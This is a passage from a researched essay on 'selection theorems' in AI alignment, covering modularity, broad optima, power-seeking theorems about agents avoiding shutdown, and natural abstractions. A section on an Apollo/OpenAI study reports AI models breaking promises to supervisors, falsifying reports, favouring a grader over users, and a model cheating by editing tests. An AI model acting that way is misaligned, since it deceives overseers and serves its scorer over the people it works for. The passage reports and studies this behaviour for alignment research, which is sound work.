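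They also needed to define a modular change of goal, which the biological papers had left to intuition. They called a change modular if a network that solves the old goal and a network that solves the new one can differ only inside a single module. A reader pointed out that if 10% of a network's parameters are enough for either task, every change qualifies, because the two networks can differ only in that 10% and leave the rest unused. The team accepted the objection. Removing the unused parameters before applying the definition seemed a promising fix, but they didn't work it out.

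The random-goals test was first on a list of ten experiments. The team invited others to run them because it had plenty of theories but only one person writing code. Two of the ten had at least begun. In simple networks on the retina task, modular solutions seemed to lie in broader optima than non-modular ones, though the team gave no figures. The comparison of modularity measures had produced the contradictory results described above. The team's series contains no report on the other eight, which included the logic circuits, connection costs that grow with distance, and whether larger networks are more modular.

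### A sign error in the argument from broad optima

The other approach to proving a theorem relied on broad optima. In his October 2021 list, Wentworth had given a short mathematical argument that weak interaction between parameters makes an optimum broad. If the argument were right, and selection favours broad optima, selection would also favour modular systems.

The argument uses the second derivatives of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Near an optimum these describe how steeply the loss curves upwards in each direction. With two parameters, they form a 2 × 2 matrix, called the Hessian, with determinant

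det = *h*₁₁*h*₂₂ − *h*₁₂²

The terms *h*₁₁ and *h*₂₂ are the curvatures for each parameter on its own. The interaction term, *h*₁₂, measures how much changing one parameter alters the effect of changing the other. A larger interaction means a smaller determinant. Wentworth took a large determinant to indicate a broad optimum, so he concluded that optima are broadest when interactions are weak.

Strong curvature makes an optimum narrow. *Hessian and Basin volume*, a primer on the subject, approximates the loss by a paraboloid to estimate the size of the region where the loss stays below a threshold *T*. With two parameters, the area is 2π*T*/√det(*H*), where *H* is the Hessian, so a larger determinant means a smaller region.

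If both curvatures are 1 and the parameters do not interact, the determinant is 1 and the area is 2π*T*. An interaction of 0.8 reduces the determinant to 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Its square root is 0.6, so the area grows by a factor of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. The interaction stretches the circle into a long ellipse, along which changes in one parameter compensate for changes in the other. This makes the optimum broader, which is the opposite of what Wentworth concluded.

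In the comments, a reader objected that in one dimension the argument would make a sharper curve count as a broader peak. Wentworth replied that he might well have made a sign error and that the argument could be exactly wrong. He had been picturing round peaks as large and peaks that were long and narrow as small, and he suspected that he had held the wrong quantities fixed. Another commenter got the opposite result from a direct calculation and hoped to join the camp the following month to work on the question.

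One suggested correction was to use the inverse of the Hessian, whose determinant does grow with the size of the region. This can preserve the conclusion, but only by changing what is held constant. If the diagonal entries of the inverse stay at 1 while its off-diagonal entry rises from 0 to 0.8, the region's area shrinks to 0.6 of its original size. This comparison holds constant how sharply the loss rises when one parameter moves and the other is free to adjust, whereas the original held constant how sharply it rises when the other parameter stays put. The argument doesn't establish which of these selection would hold constant, so the determinant alone can't show whether selection favours modularity.

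Wentworth had also given an argument that doesn't use the determinant. A module may contain thousands of parameters but pass only a few numbers to the rest of the system. Many changes inside the module will not affect those numbers, and so will not affect performance. Each such change is a free direction, along which the loss stays flat.

This argument also has a gap, as a commenter pointed out. A network without modules can be treated as one big module, and many changes to its internals also leave its output unchanged. Suppose a network has 100 parameters and keeping its output fixed imposes 10 constraints, which leaves 90 free directions. If the network consists of two modules and the number passed between them must also stay fixed, that adds a constraint and leaves 89. By this count, modularity looks like a disadvantage. To complete the argument, someone would have to show that splitting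 a network into modules creates free directions that an unsplit network lacks.

### Counting features

The last post in the team's series changed the question from modules to features. In August 2022, McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, worked out what the Hessian contains when a network fits its training data perfectly. With squared error, and up to a constant factor, each entry is

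*h*ⱼₖ = Σₓ (∂*f*/∂*θ*ⱼ)(∂*f*/∂*θ*ₖ)

where *f* is the network's output, *θ*ⱼ and *θ*ₖ are two of its parameters, and the sum runs over the training examples *x*. The team called the derivatives ∂*f*/∂*θ*ⱼ the network's features. Large features make the optimum narrow, and features that overlap make it broad.

A small example connects this with the determinant. Let *f*(*x*) = *θ*₁*x* + *θ*₂*x*², trained only on *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. The features *x* and *x*² are equal at both points, so every entry of the Hessian is 1 and the determinant is 0. This is the earlier example with the interaction raised from 0.8 to 1. Raising *θ*₁ and lowering *θ*₂ by the same amount doesn't change the output on the training data, so the optimum is a line rather than a point. The same adjustment does change the output at *x* = 2, so networks inside one broad optimum can behave differently on new inputs.

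The calculation supports the critics of the 2021 argument, and it favours networks with few independent features, whether or not those features form modules. The team still expected a connection with modularity, but for an informal reason. Vivek Hebbar had argued in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* that networks which discard information about their inputs tend to have flatter optima. A module also discards information, because it passes on only a summary of what happens inside it.

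A commenter noted that the derivation treats the output as a single number, and that the formula needs extra terms for losses other than squared error. The commenter also asked whether "feature" was more than a new name for a derivative. In the team's example, the features were recognisable functions such as *x* and cos *x*, but only because the output depended linearly on the parameters. According to *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, using the breadth of optima to judge how well networks generalise mostly went out of fashion.

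### The argument from free directions, repaired

Bushnaq continued the work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) supplied much of what the argument from free directions had lacked. The paper draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of which solutions Bayesian learning favours when many parameter settings give the same behaviour.

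Its central quantity is an effective parameter count, which measures how quickly the low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance for error gets tighter. An ordinary parameter adds one to the count and a completely free parameter adds nothing. The loss *w*₁²*w*₂² is an intermediate case. At (0, 0), either parameter can change freely while the other stays at zero, but changing both raises the loss. The flat region is a cross instead of a whole plane, so the effective count is 1, although the two apparently free directions would suggest 0.

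Two free directions can cancel each other out like this only if they interact. Directions in separate modules don't interact, so their freedoms add up. In a non-modular network with the same number of apparent free directions, some may cancel out, so the modular network has fewer effective parameters and a broader optimum, all else being equal. This provides the extra freedom needed to answer the one-big-module objection.

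The argument holds the connections between modules fixed, though. Changing those connections might add more free directions, which Bushnaq and colleagues had no way to count. They wrote that they "cannot confidently conclude" that more modular networks have lower effective counts overall. Non-modular solutions might also be so much more numerous that the broadest optimum is usually one of them, although Bushnaq and colleagues knew of no compelling reason to expect this.

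No general modularity theorem of the kind Wentworth asked for appears to exist today. This heuristic argument is the closest the project's members came to one. A proof would have to account for the connections between modules. It would also have to show that real training favours a low effective count, because the relevant results of singular learning theory apply most directly to a different kind of learning.

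Bushnaq and colleagues proved a narrower result for a simple kind of layered network. Certain redundancies lower the effective count, and each such reduction allows a researcher to rewrite the network with at least one fewer interaction between neighbouring layers. For instance, if two neurons always carry the same value, all the weights leaving one of them can move to the other. If the next layer has 50 neurons, this removes 50 connections, and the network behaves as before on its training data. The proof concerns sparse connections, which is a weaker property than modularity because a network can have few connections and still spread them so evenly that no group of neurons stands apart.

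The analysis also suggested how to weigh connections when looking for modules, a problem the team had raised with *Q*. Under some simplifying assumptions, connections between modules add up on a logarithmic scale, and those below the square root of the tolerated loss don't count. If the tolerated loss is one in a million, the cut-off is 0.001. Two independent connections of strength 0.01 are each ten times the cut-off, and together they constrain the network as much as one connection of strength 0.1, which is a hundred times the cut-off. Adding the strengths directly would give 0.02.

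### Looking for modules in trained networks

The 2022 post ended with a plan to look at networks through their independent features instead of their neurons, and see whether clearer parts emerged. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) carried out this plan. In each layer, the method discards directions that barely vary or have no effect on the next layer, then rotates the rest so that they should interact as little as possible across layers. A program then searches the resulting map of interactions for modules, using a version of *Q* with the new logarithmic weights. The baseline was principal component analysis, a standard method that picks out the directions in which a layer varies most.

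The researchers first tried the method on five small transformers, the type of network used in language models, trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks solve the task with waves of several frequencies, so a good method should put each frequency in its own module. The method nearly did so in one network, which the researchers had picked because it was the simplest, and they had adjusted the settings for it. The results for the other four were less clear, and the researchers concluded that their search for modules was unreliable. The method was better at leaving out irrelevant features. In the middle layer it kept about 3 across all five networks, while the baseline kept about 14.

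The clearest success came from five small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of animals and vehicles. Interactions were sparser than the baseline's in every layer of every network, and 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In each layer, the method also found a single direction that accounted for nearly all of the network's ability to tell animals from vehicles. In the final layer, that direction alone separated them almost as well as the whole network did. When the researchers corrected that direction by hand to match the true category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had understood what it did. But these were weak classifiers, only somewhat better than a simple statistical model applied to the pixels.

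The method failed on both language models the researchers tried, GPT2-small (85 million parameters) and TinyStories-1M (one million). They could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions in GPT2-small, but only with a relatively large drop in performance, and the baseline gave much the same result. The features were hard to interpret, apart from a few directions that tracked a word's position in the text. The researchers found no evidence of modules in either model's interaction maps.

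That doesn't establish that language models lack modules, because the method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. The researchers suspected that this assumption was wrong for language models, which may represent many rarely used features in the same space, and they hoped to extend the method to handle this. The experiments also didn't compare different kinds of selection, as the camp's had, so they couldn't have explained what causes modules even if they had found a clear set. Bushnaq continued to work on interpreting trained networks, and is one of the many co-authors of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what remains unsolved in that field.

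## 2022–2023: early reviews, and the objection that training does not select for optimal agents

LessWrong users review each year's posts about a year later, once they can see which have lasted. Wentworth's founding post did well in the review of 2021 posts. Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, rated the programme among the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment because it applies directly to machine learning. She thought it gave researchers a rigorous way to study inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. She praised the plan and its practical advice but mentioned no results.

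The longest review came from a user called DragonGod, who compared selection theorems to the theory of algorithms. A program that sorts five items by comparing them in pairs must distinguish 5! = 120 possible orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders. The program therefore needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case, whatever language or computer it uses. DragonGod hoped for equally general statements about AI systems that would still hold after developers changed the architecture. DragonGod thought the best candidates were properties that emerge as optimisation approaches its limit, because a limit is often easier to describe than the stages before it.

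But the sorting bound applies only to programs that sort correctly every time. A program with six comparisons can still sort 64 of the 120 orders correctly, or about 53%, and a selection process that scores average performance might keep it.

Thomas Kwa commented on the post about a year after DragonGod. His main lesson from it was that any argument from coherence has to end in a claim about selection. But he had seen little research on selection theorems since 2021, and he wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at the time. He was right that little work used the name "selection theorems", since the AI Safety Camp project on modularity was the only organised attempt, but other researchers were proving results of the same kind without using the name, including a family of theorems about power-seeking.

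### Theorems about artifacts

DragonGod's main reservation was that theorems about agents might not apply to the first AGI if it were trained like a base language model. Such a model is trained only to predict text. It can write working code, yet it is hard to say what goal it has, if any. DragonGod granted that people can describe any physical system as an agent, but describing a calculator that way doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

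The proposed replacement was "artifact", meaning any product of an optimisation process. The human brain is an artifact of natural selection, and a trained network is an artifact of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters in small steps. Even the number 1.41421356 counts, because a procedure for approximating the square root of 2 produces it.

DragonGod then distinguished two kinds of theorem. A constructor theorem shows what optimisation will produce, given an objective and a space of possible designs. An artifact theorem shows which objectives would have produced a given kind of artifact. DragonGod suggested looking for artifact theorems about general intelligence, which would identify the tasks that select for it. The maze argument from 2021 is an informal, small-scale example. A fixed maze selects for a memorised route, while a maze that keeps changing may select for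 a robot that plans.

DragonGod proved no theorem of either kind. The broader definition has little downside, since some existing work already fits it. The camp team's networks, which recognised patterns on a tiny retina, were hardly agents either. The worry about base models has also become less pressing, because AI companies now train language models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward for the results of its actions, and training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. This makes language models more like the agents in the theorems, but doesn't make them optimal.

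### The optimality objection

An optimal policy collects as much reward as any policy could. Mathematicians like to work with optimal policies because they have a short definition. The policy that training finds depends on the network, the data and chance, so a theorem about optimal policies applies to it only if training gets near the optimum.

There are good reasons to doubt that training selects for optimal agents. One researcher made the point to Alex Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems, by asking what the optimal policy for a human being would look like. The best arrangement of neurons for reproduction would probably have babies born knowing an enormous amount, but that doesn't help anyone predict how actual people behave.

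A nearly optimal regulator may still lack a distinction that the theorem requires. In the Gooder Regulator example, the optimal memory separates a storm on the radar (a 90% chance of rain) from a falling barometer (70%), because only the storm justifies paying 80 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains. Suppose a simpler regulator merges the two and always declines at 80 cents. It gives up an expected profit of 10 cents whenever a storm coincides with that price. If storms appear on one morning in a hundred and the price is 80 cents half the time, this costs an average of 0.05 cents a day. Training measures performance on noisy samples, so it could easily miss a difference that small.

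Theorems about optimal policies usually define optimality in terms of reward. In 2022 Turner argued against the common assumption that a trained agent would choose its actions to get reward, the way a chess program chooses moves to win. He had believed this himself throughout a PhD on reinforcement learning.

### What reward does in training

Turner's argument begins with what the training rule does. In the simplest version of the methods he discussed, known as policy gradients, the update after an action *a* in situation *s* is

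Δ*θ* = *η* *R* ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

Here *θ* stands for the network's parameters, *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network chooses action *a* in state *s*, *R* is the reward that followed, and *η* is a small constant. The gradient, ∇ log *π*, is the direction in which moving the parameters makes that action more likely. The reward scales this movement, so a reward of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a reward of 1, and a negative reward moves them the other way. The rule does not require the network to represent reward, let alone to want it.

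In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was computing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and closing the gripper around it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. A robot that wanted reward would then try to press the button, but this one has been reinforced for tidying and has no reason to press it unless training also strengthened thoughts about the button.

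Turner argued that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. This was his answer to the objection that training should produce agents that pursue reward, because it selects for agents that collect a lot of it. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people care more directly about food, friends and children.

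Some reinforcement learning algorithms do provably converge to an optimal policy. The proofs require the learner to try everything, including actions that would destroy it, and real agents don't explore like that. Turner pointed out that if some drug on the other side of the world gave a huge reward, a learner covered by such a proof would eventually travel there and take it.

This argument is separate from the point about falling short of the optimum, because a network might score almost perfectly without having reward as its goal, or have that goal and pursue it badly. The argument also doesn't affect many selection theorems. Kelly's result describes how the winning gambler bets, and the Gooder Regulator theorem describes the information that good decisions require. Neither depends on what the gambler or regulator wants. The argument challenges the theorems that treat the training reward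 as the trained agent's goal, the best known of which Turner had proved himself.

### What the power-seeking theorems proved

Some researchers had long worried that advanced AI agents with very different goals might all resist shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with resources and without being switched off. Others had dismissed this as projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2021.

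Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) · E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state *s*, with later rewards discounted by a factor *γ* per step. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for being in *s*, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can stay forever in its current state or in one other gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3, so having more options gives it more power.

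The main theorems rest on a counting argument, which is easiest to see in the video game Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man can turn left into a ghost and die, or turn right and finish with either a cherry or an apple. Any three different values, say 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways.

| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
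| 5 | 10 | 0 | apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | cherry |

Staying alive is best in four of the six cases. The proof applies the same reasoning to whole environments. For each reward function that makes death optimal, swapping rewards between states gives at least one that makes survival optimal. Turner and colleagues concluded that, for most reward functions, an agent maximising its long-run average reward avoids shutdown if it has several other states in which it could remain.

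"Most" here means most ways of assigning the same rewards to the states, with each assignment counting equally. The paper acknowledges that developers don't choose reward functions at random, but adds that good ones may be hard to specify. The theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely. The paper concedes that learned policies are "rarely optimal" in complex environments, but predicts that its main conclusions will still apply.

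### The same argument without optimality

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They considered any procedure that takes parameters and chooses between two sets of outcomes, *A* and *B*. The parameters might be a reward function or anything else that influences the choice. The procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B* if rearranging the parameters can turn a choice of *A* into a choice of *B*. If each parameter setting that leads to *A* has *n* rearrangements that lead to *B*, and all of these are distinct, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to *B* as to *A*.

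The theorem covers some very unintelligent procedures. One example takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 for any other number saves him, so five of the six settings keep him alive, even though the procedure doesn't maximise anything. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always chooses the ghost, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

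To connect this with learning, Turner and Tadepalli used *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores dangerous rooms and collects items. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room, whatever the rewards. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and that the first room contains a key and the others contain a sword. If the algorithm trains an agent that stays in the first room, the key must have a larger reward than the sword. Swapping the two rewards produces an agent that leaves to fetch the sword. At least half of the reward settings therefore produce an agent that leaves, and this conclusion does not require the agent to play optimally.

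Turner and Tadepalli suggested that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a good method is largely one that can train agents for many different tasks. If so, more capable methods would produce stronger tendencies to seek power. They presented the step to real-world agents as speculation, since it depends on whether different rewards instil different goals in the network. In a footnote they acknowledged Turner's argument that reward needn't become the goal.

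The result also depends on what the parameters assign values to. Suppose the player will die unless the first move is down the ladder, so that four of the five possible moves are fatal. If the parameters assign values directly to moves, most settings kill the player. If they assign values to the situations the player can end up in, most settings keep the player alive, because many more of those situations are open to a living player. The theorem therefore gives opposite predictions in the two cases. To apply it to a trained network, researchers would need to know that training instils preferences about outcomes, which the theorem does not establish.

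### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna, who had praised Wentworth's programme for its relevance to machine learning, tried to fill this gap. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar accepted that an agent may not learn to pursue its training reward, but assumed that it learns some goal and that its behaviour during training was optimal for that goal. They called the set of all such goals the training-compatible goal set.

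The video game CoinRun shows why this set can contain unwanted goals. Developers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so its behaviour fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When testers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or reach *n* other states that it can keep returning to. If its goal makes shutdown the best choice, the agent must value the shutdown state more than any of the *n* others, because it can visit shutdown only once and the others repeatedly. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of one of the other states gives a goal under which the agent stays on. There are *n* such swaps, so for each goal under which the agent shuts down, there are at least *n* under which it stays on. With nine states to return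 to, the agent stays on under at least 90% of the goals.

A state counts towards *n* only if the agent is patient enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state that the agent can enter on the next step and never leave is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 visits. If the agent cannot reach it until the thirtieth step, the discounted visits add up to only about 0.5, less than the single visit to shutdown, so the state does not count.

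The result depends heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that no state from training is reachable from the new situation. Every swap then leaves the goal compatible with training, because the agent has had no experience of the states involved. If training had taught it something about the value of even some of those states, a swap could make the goal incompatible with training. The second assumption is that training picks a goal from the set uniformly at random. Real training has inductive biases, which might favour goals that accept shutdown or goals that resist it. Krakovna and Kramar listed these assumptions and hoped that later work would relax them.

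Their proof avoids Turner's objection about reward, but only partly avoids the objection about optimality. The agent no longer has to be optimal for its training reward, but it does have to act optimally for its learned goal, both throughout training and in a situation it has never encountered.

### Turner's second thoughts

Turner became one of the harshest critics of the original theorems. He later wrote that the 2021 paper makes a serious mistake by treating reward as the agent's goal. He thought the 2022 paper made the same mistake to a lesser degree. He still found the mathematics of retargetability beautiful, but now considered optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. He also conceded that the other researcher had been right in their earlier exchange about the optimal human, and that ignoring the point had made his own work less useful.

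He still thought the theorems were interesting as results about agents with utility functions inside them. If an agent has preferences over outcomes and plans competently to satisfy them, the counting argument applies to those preferences. But the theorems assume, rather than show, that training produces such agents.

Philosophers reached related conclusions about what the theorems can support. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examined several of them, including Krakovna and Kramar's, and argued that they don't establish what the case for existential risk from AI needs. The more sympathetic *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that this idea may be of little help in predicting what an agent will do. It argues that the idea is more predictive for agents that expect a chance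 at absolute or near-absolute power.

### Which theorems can do without optimality

The optimality objection is weaker against selection theorems in general than against the 2021 power-seeking theorems. In Wentworth's founding post, a selection theorem can describe "most" optima, broad optima, or the optima that a particular selection pressure reaches. Selection also needs only differences in score, so a process can favour one design over another when both are far from the best.

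This objection does not undermine Kelly's theorem, because the proof compares the long-run growth rates of the gamblers who are present. Suppose the ideal stake on Kelly's coin is 20%, but the only gamblers stake 10% and 40%. The 10% gambler still ends up with nearly all the money, because that gambler's wealth grows while the other's slowly shrinks. The objection does not undermine the retargetability theorem either, since that theorem does not involve an optimum, but anyone applying it must still show that a real training process is retargetable in the relevant way.

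This objection defeats the Gooder Regulator theorem as Wentworth stated it. The proof requires the best possible decisions and the smallest possible memory, and the example of the regulator that merged storms with a falling barometer shows that a tiny shortfall can make its conclusion false. One remedy, used in several later proofs about world models, is to prove a version that explicitly allows for regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible performance. The other is to replace the assumption of optimality with a mathematical account of what training favours, as singular learning theory tries to do.

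Such repairs do not help a theorem that assumes the agent wants its reward. Whether an agent wants its reward depends on what training instils, and by 2026 researchers could test Turner's claim about this on a large commercial model.

### A test on OpenAI's o3

The test comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues summarised it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) and described it in full in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Both kinds of model behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers had to create conditions in which they would behave differently.

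They did this by changing what the model believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another, while the second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy uses the style its grader rewards more often than the second copy uses that same style, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because models can recognise such a statement as a test. Documents about the grader alone wouldn't have worked either, because models tended to infer that users wanted the same thing.

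Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the model's preference changed comparatively little over the run. This suggests that the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents' contents.

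A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and was then given a task it could complete only with that tool. The table gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
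| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often in the 87% condition as it had before reading any of the documents. It was already breaking its promises, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly stop. The pattern also appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report.

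The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. The gap rose only from 2 points to 15 for a second model, Kimi K2.5, which Redwood thought the training had affected less. The researchers also trained models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

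The evidence is limited because the upward trend comes from a single training run of one family of models, and the tasks were mostly short. Training on the documents might also have changed more than the intended belief, though the researchers found that none of the alternative explanations they examined accounted for the trend.

These results count against part of Turner's case. In 2022 he expected thoughts about reward to be rare early in training, so training was unlikely to strengthen them. But a language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged this in 2025 and said he now considered reward-driven agents more likely than he once had. In o3, reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened a tendency to act on beliefs about the grader.

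They don't refute Turner's central claim that trained agents won't care primarily about the reward signal itself. He separates an agent that wants the signal from one that finds unintended ways to make its work score well. By his test, an agent of the first kind reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and tries to influence the signal directly. In the experiment with the promise, finishing the task and satisfying the grader went together, so the model never had to choose. A transcript from a late version of o3 comes closer. Asked for a random odd number, the model noticed a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. But the researchers picked that example for its clarity, and the model gave the answer the grader rewarded without tampering with the grader.

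The method also can't show why a model sides with its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several similar things a model might care about, and that the risks differ between them. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models' misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles a drive to perform well in training and tests.

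An honest model and a grader-pleasing one can earn exactly the same score throughout training, so a selection theorem based only on the score can't determine which of them will emerge. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to favour following the grader, because that strategy earns high scores in many different environments. Their selection argument is plausible, but they present it as an expectation rather than a theorem.

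## 2022–2025: Wentworth's plans turn to natural abstractions

From 2022 to 2025 Wentworth spent most of his time on natural abstractions. While other researchers argued about what training instils in an agent, he was working on which concepts an agent will have at all, a question he thought had to come first. Around the end of each year he published an update to his 2021 plan, and the updates record how well he thought the work was going.

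*Natural Abstraction*, LessWrong's reference page on the idea, gives Wentworth's hypothesis in two parts. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. The second is that many kinds of minds will learn to use roughly the same small summaries. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), illustrate this with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse could predict the effects of the cat's position and direction, but never those of each hair's movement.

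An early failure helps explain why Wentworth put abstraction before agency. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he described looking for a very simple set of beliefs embedded in the equations of a model of how *E. coli* steers towards food. The search was numerically unstable because far too many answers fit the problem. He concluded that his definition of an agent lacked some constraint. One candidate was that the variables in an agent's world model should correspond to real things in its environment, but stating that precisely requires a theory of what counts as a thing.

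### Theory ahead of practice

An early result, the Telephone Theorem, concerns which information survives being passed on many times. For example, a line of people might whisper "yes" or "no" from one to the next, with each person mishearing the message one time in ten. After *n* steps it is correct with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ, which is 90% after one step, 55% after ten and barely above 50% after twenty. But if everyone correctly passes on the language of the message, then far down the line the language is all that a listener can learn about the original.

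Wentworth's theorem covers any chain *X*₀ → *X*₁ → *X*₂ → … in which each link depends only on the one before. The information that *X*ₙ carries about *X*₀ can't increase as *n* grows or fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Near that limit, each step loses almost no information, and what remains must be carried by quantities that have the same value at neighbouring links. Jenner and colleagues formally proved a version in which each link has a summary that keeps all the information *X*ₙ carries about *X*₀, and these summaries converge. The summary can be the posterior P(*X*₀ | *X*ₙ), the same kind of object that the regulator must store in the Gooder Regulator theorem.

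Wentworth hoped to make abstractions computable by looking for quantities on which different parts of a system agree. A full table of how one part of a wooden chair depends on another grows exponentially with the number of patches of wood. Looking for quantities on which the two parts agree means solving equations, which is hard but much more tractable.

In December 2022, Wentworth reported that the efficient algorithms he had wanted by the middle of that year basically hadn't happened. He and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and neither got it to work. A more limited calculation inside a small image-generating network had gone quite well. He thought theory had moved considerably faster than expected and practice slightly slower. He noted that this pattern can mean a theory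 is losing touch with reality, but he considered the gap too small to worry about yet.

Wentworth was slightly more optimistic than a year earlier. In 2021 he had privately estimated that the plan would take about eight years, and he now thought seven remained. He also guessed, with 40% confidence, that alignment researchers would converge within one or two years on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

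In his 2022 update, Wentworth reported a satisfying proof that natural abstractions give probability distributions a convenient mathematical form. By March 2023 he had told Jenner and colleagues that the proof was wrong and that he thought the statement itself had an 80% chance of being false.

### Two reviews in March 2023

Jenner and colleagues met Wentworth to check their understanding, then wrote out his results with full proofs where they could. They thought the subject was important and were glad someone was working on it, but they didn't accept his estimate that the core theory was "80% nailed down".

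One gap concerned how a mind encodes an abstraction. Wentworth's results were about information, and two variables can contain the same information even if one can't be computed from the other in practice. Some functions used in cryptography, for example, are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An AI could have a concept that contains exactly the same information as the human concept "tree", but in a form that people can't read. Wentworth agreed, and said that encoding had been his main project for the previous month.

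The reviewers also showed that whether information is redundant can depend on how someone describes the system. Suppose two particles are always either both on the left or both on the right. Either particle's position then reveals which side the other is on, so that information is redundant. Describing the same pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles removes the redundancy. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into regions, and that no evolving creature receives its sensory data in scrambled coordinates. The reviewers weren't convinced, because physicists routinely use the centre of mass.

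His theorems also concerned infinite distances, while people use abstractions at finite ones. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but is irrelevant to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this objection too, and later said the finite case had turned out harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts under review.

The most important gap for the selection theorems programme was the lack of a theorem showing that selection produces minds that share abstractions. Wentworth also had not proved that the summaries are small, though he had once called that claim "basically proven"; he later admitted that he had been overexcited. The reviewers thought the evidence from neural networks was mixed. Different image classifiers often develop similar internal features, but one study found that networks trained on a simple algebraic task learned different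 representations even when they had the same design and received the same data in the same order.

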